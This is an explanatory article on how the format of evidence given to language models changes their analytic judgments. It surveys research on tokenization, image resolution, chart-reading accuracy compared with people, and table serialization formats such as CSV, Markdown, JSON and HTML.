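# How the format of evidence changes language model judgments in data analysis

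## The forms in which a model can receive data

An analyst can give a large language model data as a table, a chart, a few averages or a sentence describing the results, and ask what conclusions follow. The evidence format is the form in which the model receives the data. A model's conclusion can change with the format even when the facts stay the same, much as people draw different conclusions from a graph and a table of the same numbers.

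Take two computer systems, A and B, and the number of errors each made in eight successive weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| System B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Each system made 28 errors, an average of 3.5 a week. A reader of the table can work out anything about these counts, though it takes a moment to find that A made exactly one error fewer than B in each of the first seven weeks and seven more in the eighth. On a line plot, A's last point is obviously far above the rest, but if the axis has few gridlines, the reader may be unable to tell 11 from 10 or 12. Someone who receives only the two means will probably conclude that the systems perform alike, and cannot recover the eighth week's counts. With a one-sentence description, the reader's conclusion depends on what the writer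 chose to say. "System A made fewer errors than system B in seven weeks out of eight" and "System A's errors jumped from 2 to 11 in the last week" are both true, but they would lead a buyer to opposite conclusions.

The table and a carefully labelled plot are informationally equivalent. *Flexibility in data interpretation* (2013), a psychology article on graphs and tables, uses Herbert Simon's definition, in which two representations are equivalent if a reader can reconstruct either one perfectly from the other. The table and the mean are not equivalent, because the table cannot be reconstructed from the mean. Simon and Jill Larkin later pointed out that equivalent formats need not be equally easy to use. A plot with every value legible on the analyst's screen may lose some of them before the model receives it, and it is then no longer equivalent to the table.

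### How text reaches the model

A language model takes in a sequence, so software must first write the table as one string, a step called serialization. In CSV, the simplest format, the last week becomes the line "8,11,4". A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The model's later computation uses only those vectors and their order.

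Serialization turns the grid into a string, in which seven rows of other numbers separate the 11 from the heading "A" and only the commas show which column it belongs to. In their survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), Tian, Li and colleagues regard this loss of structure as the basic weakness of the text format, and report that models are sensitive to reorderings of rows and columns that don't change a table's meaning. Losing the structure does less harm when the model only has to look up a value. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which one column held the answer among up to 60 distractors. For most table widths, the model scored at or near the maximum at finding and copying the right column.

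A tokenizer can also split a number into several tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) explain in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that Llama 3 encodes 347 as one token and Qwen 2 encodes it as three. System A's 11 is therefore one token for Llama 3 and two for Qwen 2. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). These models must therefore split a count of 1204 into more than one token. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) blames tokenization for the well-known mistake of judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9.

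It is less clear how much harm splitting the *input* numbers does. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition and separately varied how the inputs and the answers were split. The course of learning depended mostly on how the answers were split, but the inputs still made some difference. Among models that had to produce each answer as a single token, the best checkpoints got 98.9% of sums right when the input numbers were split into digits and 85.3% when they were left whole. These models have only four layers, so they are a weak guide to the size of the effect in a commercial system.

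A model receives every token of a long table but does not use them all equally. One large model in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) answered 93.07% of questions that required combining information when the input was 32,000 tokens long, and 60.70% at 200,000. Position matters even in tables that fit comfortably in the context window. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues took 60 cases in which a table contained errors that people had checked, and moved the faulty rows without changing any row's contents, the question or the right answer. GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant faulty rows 43.9% of the time when they were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the end. Two other models showed the same pattern, and all three did worse when the faulty rows were far apart.

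A model that can run code may avoid some of this by leaving the table in a file and computing on it. In the same experiment, the effect of position shrank but did not disappear when the models could inspect the table with Python. Such a model still receives evidence in some format, which depends on what its code prints or draws.

### How an image reaches the model

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, but images are often scaled down before the model processes them. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives the example of an image measuring 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, which newer models receive at 2,576 by 1,449 and older ones at 1,456 by 819. An axis label 12 pixels tall in the original would be about 8 pixels tall for the newer models and under 5 for the older ones.

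The service then divides the image into square patches, 28 pixels on a side for Claude and 32 for many OpenAI models. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns the patches into vectors. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL uses another small network to merge each two-by-two block of these vectors into one vector of the same length as the text vectors. Image and text vectors then enter the language model as one sequence. A text token for "11" identifies those two digits exactly, but the vectors for a picture of "11" carry only shapes, from which the model has to infer the digits.

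*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) locates the losses in three places: the initial shrinking, the encoder's conversion of patches into tokens, and attention that spreads over blank or irrelevant regions. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the effect of shrinking by having models read random printed codes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall in an image 1,024 pixels wide, but the letters had to be 12.0 pixels tall when the image was 8,000 pixels wide. In *VisualDeltas* (2026), accuracy on two table benchmarks was roughly twice as high at full resolution as at 10% resolution. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs whose lines vary in colour or style. A model that confused the solid and dashed lines in the plot of A and B would attribute the spike to the wrong system.

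The user may get no sign that a detail has been lost. In questions about small objects in real photographs, Vohra and Xu let the models answer that the image was not detailed enough. When the detail was lost, Claude and Gemini chose that answer about half the time. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and Claude did so in 5% to 9%.

A model can read the text in an image correctly and still answer questions about it less accurately than it would from a transcript. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, had models transcribe passages from images and then answer questions about them. On questions where Qwen3-VL-8B had transcribed the answer correctly, it scored 66.4% when working from its own transcript and 55.7% when working from the image. The gap was only 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and absent for Gemini 4. Models that reason in writing before they answer tend to quote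 the evidence, and Shi's experiments suggest that this quoting closes the gap.

### Channel and representation

When an analyst replaces a table with a chart, both the channel and the representation change, and studies often treat the two as one. The channel is how the evidence enters the model, as text or as an image. The representation is the form the evidence takes, whether a table, a plot, summary statistics or prose. In principle, a model can receive any representation through either channel.

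| Representation | Text channel | Image channel |
|---|---|---|
| Table | CSV, Markdown or HTML string | screenshot or scan of the table |
| Plot | plotting code, or a file of drawing instructions | the drawn chart |
| Summary statistics | "mean 3.5" typed out | picture of a results box |
| Prose | typed sentence | scanned page |

Plotting code usually contains the numbers, so a model that receives a plot as code is more or less reading a table. Most charts are therefore given to models as images. Comparing a typed table with a chart image changes both the channel (text or image) and the representation (table or chart), so if the model does worse with the chart, either change may be the cause. Adding an image of the table as a third condition separates the two effects. The table image differs from the typed table only in channel and from the chart image only in representation. The facts,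 the question, the model and its tools must also stay the same, and all text in the images must be large enough to read.

*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares how models perform when given the same tables as typed markup and as images. Gemma 3 did better with text, InternVL3.5 did about as well or slightly better with images, and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Whether using images reduces performance therefore depends on the model.

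In *TokenSwap* (2026), Hua, Bishop and colleagues replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things the words named, and all 42 models lost between 4.2 and 47.4 points of accuracy. Most of the loss came from having to recognise what the pictures depicted, rather than from the use of images itself. Accuracy fell much less when the replacement was a picture of the *word*, and adding blank images of the same size to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point.

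The same data can also be presented as text in different ways. Megagon Labs' *Representation Matters More Than You Think in LLM Systems* reports a study that rewrote parts of tables as prose while preserving their content. Systems that answer by querying a database in SQL lost 30 to 45 percent of their performance. Language models lost less, though they performed worse on longer tables.

### Accuracy and agreement

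Most of these studies measure accuracy, the share of answers that match an answer key. A model can be equally accurate with two formats and still answer individual questions differently. If it gets 60% of questions right with each format, the questions it gets right with both may be anywhere from 20% to 60% of the total.

Some models often change their answer when the same question is given in a different form. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as an image and as a mixture of both, and counted only cases in which the model could transcribe the image correctly. On newly written systems of equations, Mistral-Small gave the same answer in all three forms on only 41.3% of questions, even though its accuracy was similar in each: 60.7% from text, 62.0% from images and 62.0% from the mixture. It was therefore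 right from text and wrong in some other form on at least 19% of the questions. Stronger models were more consistent, with GPT-5-mini giving the same answer in all three forms on 91.9% of these questions.

Models sometimes change their answers even when the format stays the same. When Vohra and Xu sent the same images a second time, models returned the same code in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting. Researchers need a repeat of this kind for comparison before they attribute changed answers to the format.

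Agreement across formats matters even more when there is no answer key. Analysts can reasonably disagree about whether system A is less reliable than system B, because the answer depends on how much weight they give to a single bad week. If a model prefers B when it receives the plot but calls the systems equal when it receives the means, the format has changed its judgment, even though neither answer is necessarily wrong.

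### Audits, safety cases and peer review

The payment ledger examined in an audit is usually long and in date order, and a false entry may be anywhere in it. If a model screens the ledger as text, the row-order effect that Zhang and colleagues found could make its chance of catching a false entry depend on the entry's date. They suggest having the model inspect several shuffled copies and pooling its findings.

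A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the case for system A depends on the claim that it never makes more than five errors in a week. A reviewing model that receives only the mean of 3.5 may accept the claim, because the mean doesn't contradict it. One cell of the table disproves the claim by showing a week with more than five errors.

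A model that reviews a scientific paper has to compare claims in the text with figures and tables, and it often receives the pages as images. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) tests models on inconsistencies that real peer reviewers had noticed in papers. At a low resolution of 72 dots per inch, most models got worse at identifying these inconsistencies, by as much as 20.1% for one open model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raising the resolution from 144 to 300 dots per inch helped only some models.

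## How accurately people and models read charts

To draw conclusions from a chart, a reader has to turn its marks back into quantities. Researchers have measured how well people do this since the 1980s, and much of the usual advice on chart design comes from their results. That advice is meant for human readers, so charts that follow it may still be hard for a vision-language model to read.

### Cleveland and McGill's ranking

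The best-known experiments are by two statisticians, William Cleveland and Robert McGill. *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984) divided chart reading into ten elementary tasks. In each, the reader judges one visual property: position along a common scale, position along scales that do not line up, length, direction, angle, area, volume, curvature, shading or colour saturation. The task depends on the chart. Readers can compare two bars on the same baseline by the positions of their tops, but they have to compare the upper segments of stacked bars by length because those segments have no common baseline. They judge angles in a pie chart and colours in a shaded map.

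In one experiment, people looked at grouped and stacked bar charts in which two bars or segments carried a mark, and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In another, they saw five numbers that added up to 100, drawn as a bar chart or a pie chart, and judged each of the four smaller numbers as a percentage of the largest. Cleveland and McGill scored each answer with a logarithm:

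error = log₂(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8)

The logarithm keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula adds 1/8 to each error, which gives a perfect answer a score of −3. Except for very small errors, a score one point higher means an error about twice as large. In week 8 of the earlier example, system A made 11 errors and system B made 4, so B's bar would be 36.4% as tall as A's. A reader who judged it to be 40% would be off by 3.6 percentage points and would score log₂(3.6 + 0.125), or about 1.9.

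*Evaluating 'Graphical Perception' with Multimodal LLMs* (Nguyen, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) quotes the human results as a benchmark for models. People's average error score was 1.035 for bar charts and 2.05 for pie charts, or typical errors of about 1.9 and 4.0 percentage points. For the grouped and stacked bars, scores ranged from 1.4 for the easiest type of chart to 2.72 for the hardest, or about 2.5 to 6.5 points.

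Cleveland and McGill combined such results with theory to rank the tasks. Position along a common scale comes first, then position along scales that do not line up, then length, angle and area, with colour last. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, tested six of these tasks and found much the same order. The two kinds of position judgment were the most accurate, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Accuracy also depended on how far apart the two objects were. Cleveland and McGill soon used the ranking in *Graphical Perception and Graphical Methods for Analyzing Scientific Data* to advise on how to encode data in a graph.

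In 2010 Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the experiments online with 50 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Scores for the grouped and stacked bars ranged from 1.25 to 2.24, slightly better than in the original experiments, and the ranking was largely the same.

### Graphs, tables and the question asked

Cleveland and McGill compared charts with other charts, while Iris Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit covers the choice between a chart and a table. According to the theory, people do best when the format suits the task, with tables suited to looking up exact values and graphs to seeing relations among values. When Vessey and Dennis Galletta tested this, people looked up single values faster and more accurately in tables, but compared differences between pairs of values better with line graphs. *Flexibility in data interpretation* lists several later studies in which graphs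 also helped people see relations among values, and one in which they did not.

The same article reports an experiment on a less obvious drawback of graphs. The researchers showed 127 students the results of an invented taste test with two drink flavours and two age groups. Each result appeared as a line graph, a table or a short text, and the students judged whether flavour affected the ratings, whether age did, and whether the two interacted. The value of every point was printed on the graphs, so all three formats contained the same information. The students took 5.46 seconds on average with graphs, 6.25 with tables and 6.29 with text, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

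Accuracy varied more from question to question when the students used graphs. They were right 77.0% of the time about flavour and 61.0% about age, compared with 74.8% and 62.7% with tables. They were also more likely to report an effect when the data contained a different effect that was irrelevant to the question. With graphs, this bias grew from 16.3 percentage points on the first question to 25.6 on the last, while with tables it stayed between 18 and 20. In *Benefits of Graphical and Symbolic Representations for Learning and Transfer*, Braithwaite and Goldstone report that average bias was lowest with text, the third format, at 17.4 points.

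The students always answered the question about age last and had no training for it, which could explain part of the drop, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They concluded that readers detect the effect of a variable more easily when it is in the legend than when it is on the horizontal axis. If an analyst plots systems A and B as two coloured lines with weeks along the horizontal axis, a reader will more readily notice that the systems differ than that errors change over time. Swapping the variables will shift the reader's attention towards the change over time.

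### Criticism of the rankings

*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, an August 2026 position paper by Reda, Sharma and other visualization researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls for an end to this line of experiments. They argue that the rankings describe how a designer turns data into marks, whereas a reader sees only the finished image. The image also depends on the data and on small choices such as whether the points are filled or hollow. Two charts with the same design but different data can therefore read very differently, and researchers cannot test every combination of design, task, data and detail.

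People sometimes compare maps more accurately with a rainbow colour scale, even though hue ranks near the bottom for conveying quantities and textbooks have long warned against rainbow maps. In one study, people asked to pick the odd one out of four maps did best with a rainbow scale and worst with the single-hue scale that experts recommend. The rainbow divides a smooth surface into bands of red, green and blue, and people use the bands to compare overall shapes. In a follow-up, the rainbow scale worked best when the maps differed in their overall distribution, and the single-hue scale worked best when they differed in a small local feature.

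Reda and colleagues propose replacing many of these experiments with a computer model of early human vision. Their model reduces an image to about 1,000 statistics on the edges it contains at different scales and angles. They trained a simple classifier on these statistics to choose which of two scatterplots had the stronger correlation. The training used no human answers, but the classifier needed about the same difference in correlation as people did to choose reliably, and like them it became more sensitive as the correlations grew stronger. So far they have tested the model on one type of chart and one task. The classifier needs retraining for each new combination, and the model does not simulate memory or attention.

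Long, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Decoding Operators*, agree that rankings cannot predict how people will perform on an untested chart, but they still break chart reading into steps. They measure the bias and spread of errors in single steps, such as moving from a curve down to an axis or finding the highest point, and then combine the steps. To find a median on a cumulative curve, for example, a reader moves across from 0.5 on the vertical axis to the curve and then down to the horizontal axis, and each move adds error. Using errors measured on such curves, they predicted how people would estimate the average height of points in a scatterplot. They tried six ways of combining the steps, and one matched both the bias and the spread of people's estimates. This result is encouraging, but that combination still needs a test on a task that wasn't used to choose it.

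The criticism leaves the original finding mostly intact. Reda and colleagues accept that people are bad at recovering quantities from hue, but they deny that accuracy on single values predicts how well someone will see a trend, a cluster or a correlation, which is what people usually want from a plot. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide for a question such as "how many errors did A make in week 8?" but a poor one for "is A getting worse?"

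### Model scores across chart types

Early tests of vision-language models found that their accuracy varied widely between charts that people read almost equally well. In *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 datasets of at most five data points in 14 ways each. They asked ten kinds of question about each chart, from reading off a value to ranking all the points, which made 140,000 questions per model. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. GPT-4o graded the answers using the underlying data, and about 99% of its grades were right in a sample the researchers checked. They also gave a tenth of the material to 27 college-level workers.

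| Percentage correct | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, values printed | 85.0 | 85.7 | 98.4 |
| Lines, values printed | 72.6 | 78.8 | 97.8 |
| Scatterplot, values printed | 75.1 | 77.5 | 97.6 |
| Pie, values printed | 69.1 | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Bars, no values | 53.4 | 68.7 | 96.2 |
| Lines, no values | 42.8 | 55.1 | 95.3 |
| Scatterplot, no values | 41.2 | 59.6 | 94.8 |
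| Area only | 22.6 | 23.1 | 81.4 |
| Colour only | 21.1 | 23.7 | 82.7 |
| Length only | 17.6 | 20.8 | 82.3 |

Printed values made the biggest difference on ordinary charts. When Zhang and colleagues removed them from bar charts, GPT-4o's score fell by 31.6 points and people's by 2.2. A model can answer most questions by reading the printed values as text, but without them it has to judge the height of a bar against the axis. GPT-4o's scores fell most on questions that depend on several such judgments. Its accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 21.0% at computing a sum or other derived figure, and from 78.3% to 36.0% at putting the bars in order. On questions about the direction of a trend, it fell only from 87.5% to 75.1%.

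To find where the reading goes wrong, Zhang and colleagues also blanked out one small region at a time in 100 bar charts and recorded how much each change affected the answer of InternVL2, an open model. On charts without printed values, the model relied on the right parts of the image in 86 cases, but in 34 of those it misread the bar against the axis and gave the wrong value. When the values were printed, it relied on the right parts in 92 cases and gave the wrong value in 13 of them.

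The last three rows of the table come from charts that show values by a single property. GPT-4o did worst with length, which Cleveland and McGill ranked above both area and colour. All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worst with length and far better with position alone, which is how an unlabelled scatterplot shows values.

This is weak evidence that models have a ranking of their own, because they could hardly read these charts and a gap of a few points between length and colour means little. With length alone, GPT-4o gave the correct range 1.6% of the time and the correct order 1.4% of the time. Much of its overall score came from questions about trends, which have only three possible answers. The people in the study did not reproduce the classic order below position either. They scored between 81% and 83% with length, colour and area. Familiarity may explain the models'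 results better. Scatterplots are common, but charts that show numbers only by the length of a floating line or the shade of a square are rare. Zhang and colleagues had to include instructions for reading them.

### Repeating the 1984 experiments with models

Nguyen and colleagues gave Cleveland and McGill's tasks to GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2-Vision. They also trained versions of Llama on each task. They report that every model beat people on bar charts and pie charts. On bar charts, the trained Llama scored −2.48 on the logarithmic error scale, compared with 1.035 for people, and its average error was 0.06.

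The comparison almost certainly mixes two units. The human score comes from errors in percentage points. If the error of 0.06 were also in percentage points, the models would be reading bars to within a small fraction of a pixel, since the images were only 100 by 100 pixels. For the grouped and stacked bars, Nguyen and colleagues say they told the models to answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, 0.06 is 6 percentage points, about three times the typical human error. The other models' average errors on bars would be between 8 and 28 points.

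The logarithmic formula hides the problem because it gives even the worst answers on a 0-to-1 scale a low error score. The largest possible error is 1, which scores log₂(1 + 0.125), or about 0.17. A model that answered 0 when the truth was 1 would therefore appear more accurate than people, whose error score was 1.035.

A similar problem affects the task in which models had to say how many dots, up to ten, were added to a cloud. Nguyen and colleagues give people a score of 5.46 for the largest cloud, which corresponds to an error of about 44. People who know the answer is at most ten would not miss by 44 dots, so the human figure is probably a percentage or in some other unit. The trained models missed by just over three dots on average. A participant who always answered "five" would miss by 2.5 on average if every number from one to ten were equally common.

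Nguyen and colleagues report that people did better than the trained models on simpler shapes. When judging angles, for example, people scored 3.22 and the trained models scored 5.01, where lower is better. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that these models read charts more accurately than people. Its comparisons between chart types are more reliable, because a model's scores on bars and pies are in the same units, whatever those units are. Four of the five models did better with bars than with pies, as people do, and Llama 3.2-Vision did very slightly better with pies.

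In *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers*, Poonam, Vázquez and Ropinski (2026) asked whether the type of network explains models' errors in reading charts. Most vision-language models process images with a vision transformer, which relates each patch of an image to all the others. The researchers trained three vision transformers from scratch on up to 100,000 images per task. They compared the best one, Swin, with people and with VGG19, an older convolutional network that analyses an image starting from small neighbouring areas.

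| Average logarithmic error (lower is better) | People | VGG19 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and pie charts | 2.05 | 2.93 | 4.21 |
| Grouped and stacked bars | 2.01 | 3.97 | 4.72 |
| Bars with and without a frame | 3.63 | 1.93 | 4.75 |
| Dots added to a cloud | 4.95 | 3.40 | 6.37 |

Swin did worst on all four. It scored almost the same on bars as on pies, and on all five types of grouped and stacked bar chart, so it showed no trace of the human ranking, whereas VGG19 did better with bars than with pies. Swin's score of 4.72 corresponds to an error of about 26 percentage points, and errors that large and uniform suggest it had barely learned the task. Commercial models use encoders trained on far more images, so this experiment provides little evidence of how well they read charts. It does make it less likely that a vision transformer's design alone produces human-like chart reading.

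### Visualization literacy tests

Models from late 2025 read whole charts much better than the models Zhang and colleagues studied. Researchers usually measure this skill with the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, which was designed for the general public and has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 kinds of chart. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, made new charts and questions on the same pattern so that models could not answer from memory, and asked each question 120 times with the options in different orders. Gemini 3 Flash got 93.68% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.12% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.94%. Claude beat the public's average on 40 of the 53 questions, and the other two each beat it on 47.

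The totals conceal some odd failures.

| Percentage correct | Public | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart: read a value | 95 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Line chart: give the range | 56 | 23 | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| Bar chart: give the range | 54 | 29 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Stacked bars: read a segment's value | 38 | 23 | 0 | 95 | 100 |

Each of these questions has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Claude's score of 0 on the stacked bars means it chose a wrong answer every time, no matter how Seto and colleagues ordered the options. Asking the same question again would not have exposed the mistake. An analyst checking such a reading needs a different format or a different model.

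Stacked segments also produced the public's worst results of the four, as Cleveland and McGill's ranking predicts, because the reader has to judge a length that does not start at zero. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had almost no trouble with them.

Claude also did worse when Seto and colleagues showed it an example chart, with a question and answer, before the real one. Its overall score fell to 57.27%, and its score for reading a value from a line chart fell from 100% to 0%. The other two models improved slightly. With some models, an analyst may therefore get worse readings by putting several charts into one prompt than by asking about each chart separately.

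These results do not prove that the newer models read quantities more precisely than people. The public took the original test and the models took the rewritten one, so they saw different charts. Choosing among four options also takes much less precision than estimating a percentage. A model that is off by five percentage points can still pick the right option if the others are far enough away. The same error would score about 2.4 on Cleveland and McGill's scale, which is worse than people do with either bars or pies.

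A literacy score also may not measure whether a reader understands a chart's main message. In *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?*, Ambati, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people the 12-question version of the test and had each of them describe in their own words 16 real charts, mostly from news outlets and government sources. Two of the researchers rated how closely each description matched the designer's intended message. People with higher test scores did no better, and the lowest scorers fully matched the message more often than the highest scorers. The study tested only people, but its result is a reason for caution about models too. A model may answer every direct question about the plot of A and B correctly and still leave the spike in week 8 out of its summary.

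### Design rules that carry over to models

Printing the values on a chart helps both people and models read it, but in Zhang and colleagues' study it helped the models far more. It helps most on charts with few data points. When they raised the number of data points from at most five to between ten and twenty, GPT-4o's accuracy fell on every type of chart, and it fell fastest on bar charts with printed values. Small numbers packed closely together are hard to read, and shrinking the image makes them harder.

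Models also seem to read bar charts better than pie charts. All seven models in that study did better with labelled bars than with labelled pies, as people did. The usual explanation, that angles are harder to judge than positions, cannot fully explain the models' results, because the values were printed on both kinds of chart. GPT-4o could give the range of values in a pie chart 94.3% of the time but could put the slices in order only 46.3% of the time, so it had trouble working with the numbers rather than finding them.

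Designers often show the same value in two ways, for example by making higher points larger. People in the study read such charts well, but the models often did not. GPT-4o scored 41.2% when position alone showed the value, 24.4% when the area of the mark also showed it, and 22.9% when position and length did. It scored 53.4% on ordinary bar charts, which use position, length and area together, but only 27.7% when Zhang and colleagues also shaded the bars by value. People scored between 94% and 97% on all five designs. Standard charts without decoration are therefore safer for a model of that generation, even where the extra cue would not hurt a human reader.

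Rules about colour are less certain to transfer from people to models. People see points of the same colour as a group, but can tell only about 6 to 12 colours apart in one plot, so designers limit the number of categories. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested whether 45 vision models group things as people do. In one task, the models counted the colours in a field of points. Their accuracy did not follow the human limit in any family of models, so a palette that suits people may have too many colours for some models and fewer than others could handle.

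In another task, models had to pick the odd colour out of three, and Athreya and Malladi compared their choices with those of human volunteers. The seven small open models that produce written answers did barely better than guessing. Eight of the 23 commercial models agreed with people more often than the best stand-alone vision encoder did, but even models from the same company differed widely.

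A model can be more accurate than people and still make different mistakes. Athreya and Malladi also had the models name objects from their silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 were more accurate than the human participants. Only four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, made mistakes on the same pictures as people about as consistently as two people do with each other. Silhouettes are not charts, but a similar difference in reading charts would matter because designers have begun to use models in place of test readers. A model that misreads different charts than people do will approve some that confuse people and reject others that people read easily.

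## Tables given as text or as an image

An analyst whose data are already in a table can avoid the problems of chart reading by giving the model the table itself, but still has to choose a text format or send an image. Early studies found large differences between text formats, but they are usually small with newer models.

### One table in four text formats

In CSV, the last three weeks of the example table look like this:

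```
week,A,B
6,3,4
7,2,3
8,11,4
```

Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, puts bars between the cells and a line under the headings:

```
| week | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 11 | 4 |
```

JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, usually writes each row as a set of names and values:

```
[{"week":6,"A":3,"B":4},
{"week":7,"A":2,"B":3},
{"week":8,"A":11,"B":4}]
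```

HTML, the language of web pages, puts a pair of tags around every row and every cell:

```
<table>
<tr><th>week</th><th>A</th><th>B</th></tr>
<tr><td>6</td><td>3</td><td>4</td></tr>
<tr><td>7</td><td>2</td><td>3</td></tr>
<tr><td>8</td><td>11</td><td>4</td></tr>
</table>
```

The table takes 24 characters in CSV, 69 in Markdown, 71 in JSON and 175 in HTML, not counting line breaks. This kind of JSON repeats the column names in every row, while the other formats give them once. HTML repeats its tags for every cell.

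Repeating names or tags with each value can make values easier to look up. In a long CSV table, thousands of tokens can separate a value from its column heading. In JSON records, the column name comes directly before each value, as in `"A": 11`. HTML's tags don't name the column, but they show where each cell begins and which cells are headings.

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) tested whether this closeness matters. Three models received a value from one named column of a 256-cell table and had to return the value from another column in the same row. The software wrote each table either row by row or column by column, and the column-by-column layout kept headings close to the values. The cells, question and answer were the same in both layouts, but the better layout depended on the table's shape. Some failures that seem to be caused by a table's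 width therefore come partly from the order in which the software writes the cells.

### Why the early comparisons disagreed

*Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (Singha, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) compared eight table formats on a version of GPT-3. Its tasks tested whether the model could locate information in a simple table.

| Percentage correct | Name the column that holds a value | Find the row that holds a value | Give the value at a row and column |
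|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 64.4 | 78.1 | 65.6 |
| Markdown | 61.4 | 73.3 | 48.7 |
| JSON | 65.0 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| HTML | 79.8 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

No format was best at every task. A snippet of Python code that defines the table had the highest overall score, and Markdown had the lowest. HTML, which Yuan Sui and colleagues had earlier favoured, was best here only for naming columns. It was also so long that sometimes only half as many rows fitted into the prompt.

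Column headings could also change how the formats ranked. When Singha and colleagues renamed the columns `col_0`, `col_1` and so on, the model's score for identifying which column a value was in rose to 89.6% with JSON and fell to 43.7% with HTML.

Markdown came out best in *TQA-Bench* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions require a model to combine several linked tables, for example to count flights or compute a correlation. The researchers compared formats on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the results for two of them at the shortest of four lengths, with token counts averaged over ten databases:

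| Format | Average tokens | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, % correct | Llama 3.1 8B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 3,730 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| Markdown | 5,400 | 48.0 | 46.6 |
| JSON | 5,750 | 36.6 | 34.3 |
| HTML | 10,500 | 44.9 | 44.0 |

The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 49.9% with Markdown and 40.6% with CSV. At the longest setting, some databases exceeded 128,000 tokens in HTML, more than the models could accept, so Qiu and colleagues left HTML out.

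The two studies differ in too many ways for their rankings to contradict each other directly. Singha and colleagues asked an older model to locate cells in one table that fitted into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues asked newer, smaller models to calculate across several tables, with inputs that ran to tens of thousands of tokens. The type of question cannot fully explain the different rankings, because even when Qiu and colleagues asked only for a single value, Llama 3.1 8B was right 86% of the time with Markdown and 65% with JSON at the shortest input length. The two studies had no models, tables or questions in common, so their results cannot show which difference changed the ranking.

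### Smaller differences in newer models

Studies from 2026 mostly find smaller gaps. *TeleTables* (January 2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, found that most models did best with HTML, but Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. Markdown was competitive in accuracy and used 42% fewer tokens.

In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of why the format matters so little. They compared Markdown and HTML tables on 2,000 questions and examined attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on each token. HTML spread attention over more tokens in the early layers, but internal representations of the two formats became increasingly alike in deeper layers. When models answered directly, accuracy differed by about two percentage points at most. When they reasoned in writing first, the difference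 reached four points for Llama 3.1 8B (62.4% for Markdown and 58.4% for HTML).

Commercial models also differ in which format works best for them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested agents that search a large collection of documents before answering. Seven of the 11 agents did better with HTML than with a hierarchical version of Markdown, though the differences were generally small. Every GPT model did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

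The broadest comparison is from October. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three large open models the same tables in six formats. One set contained 1,089 synthetic tables, ranging from plain grids to tables with merged cells and several levels of headings. The other, HiTab, contained 515 real tables with hierarchical headings. HTML can record that a heading such as "2026" spans two columns called "budget" and "spent", but CSV and ordinary Markdown cannot.

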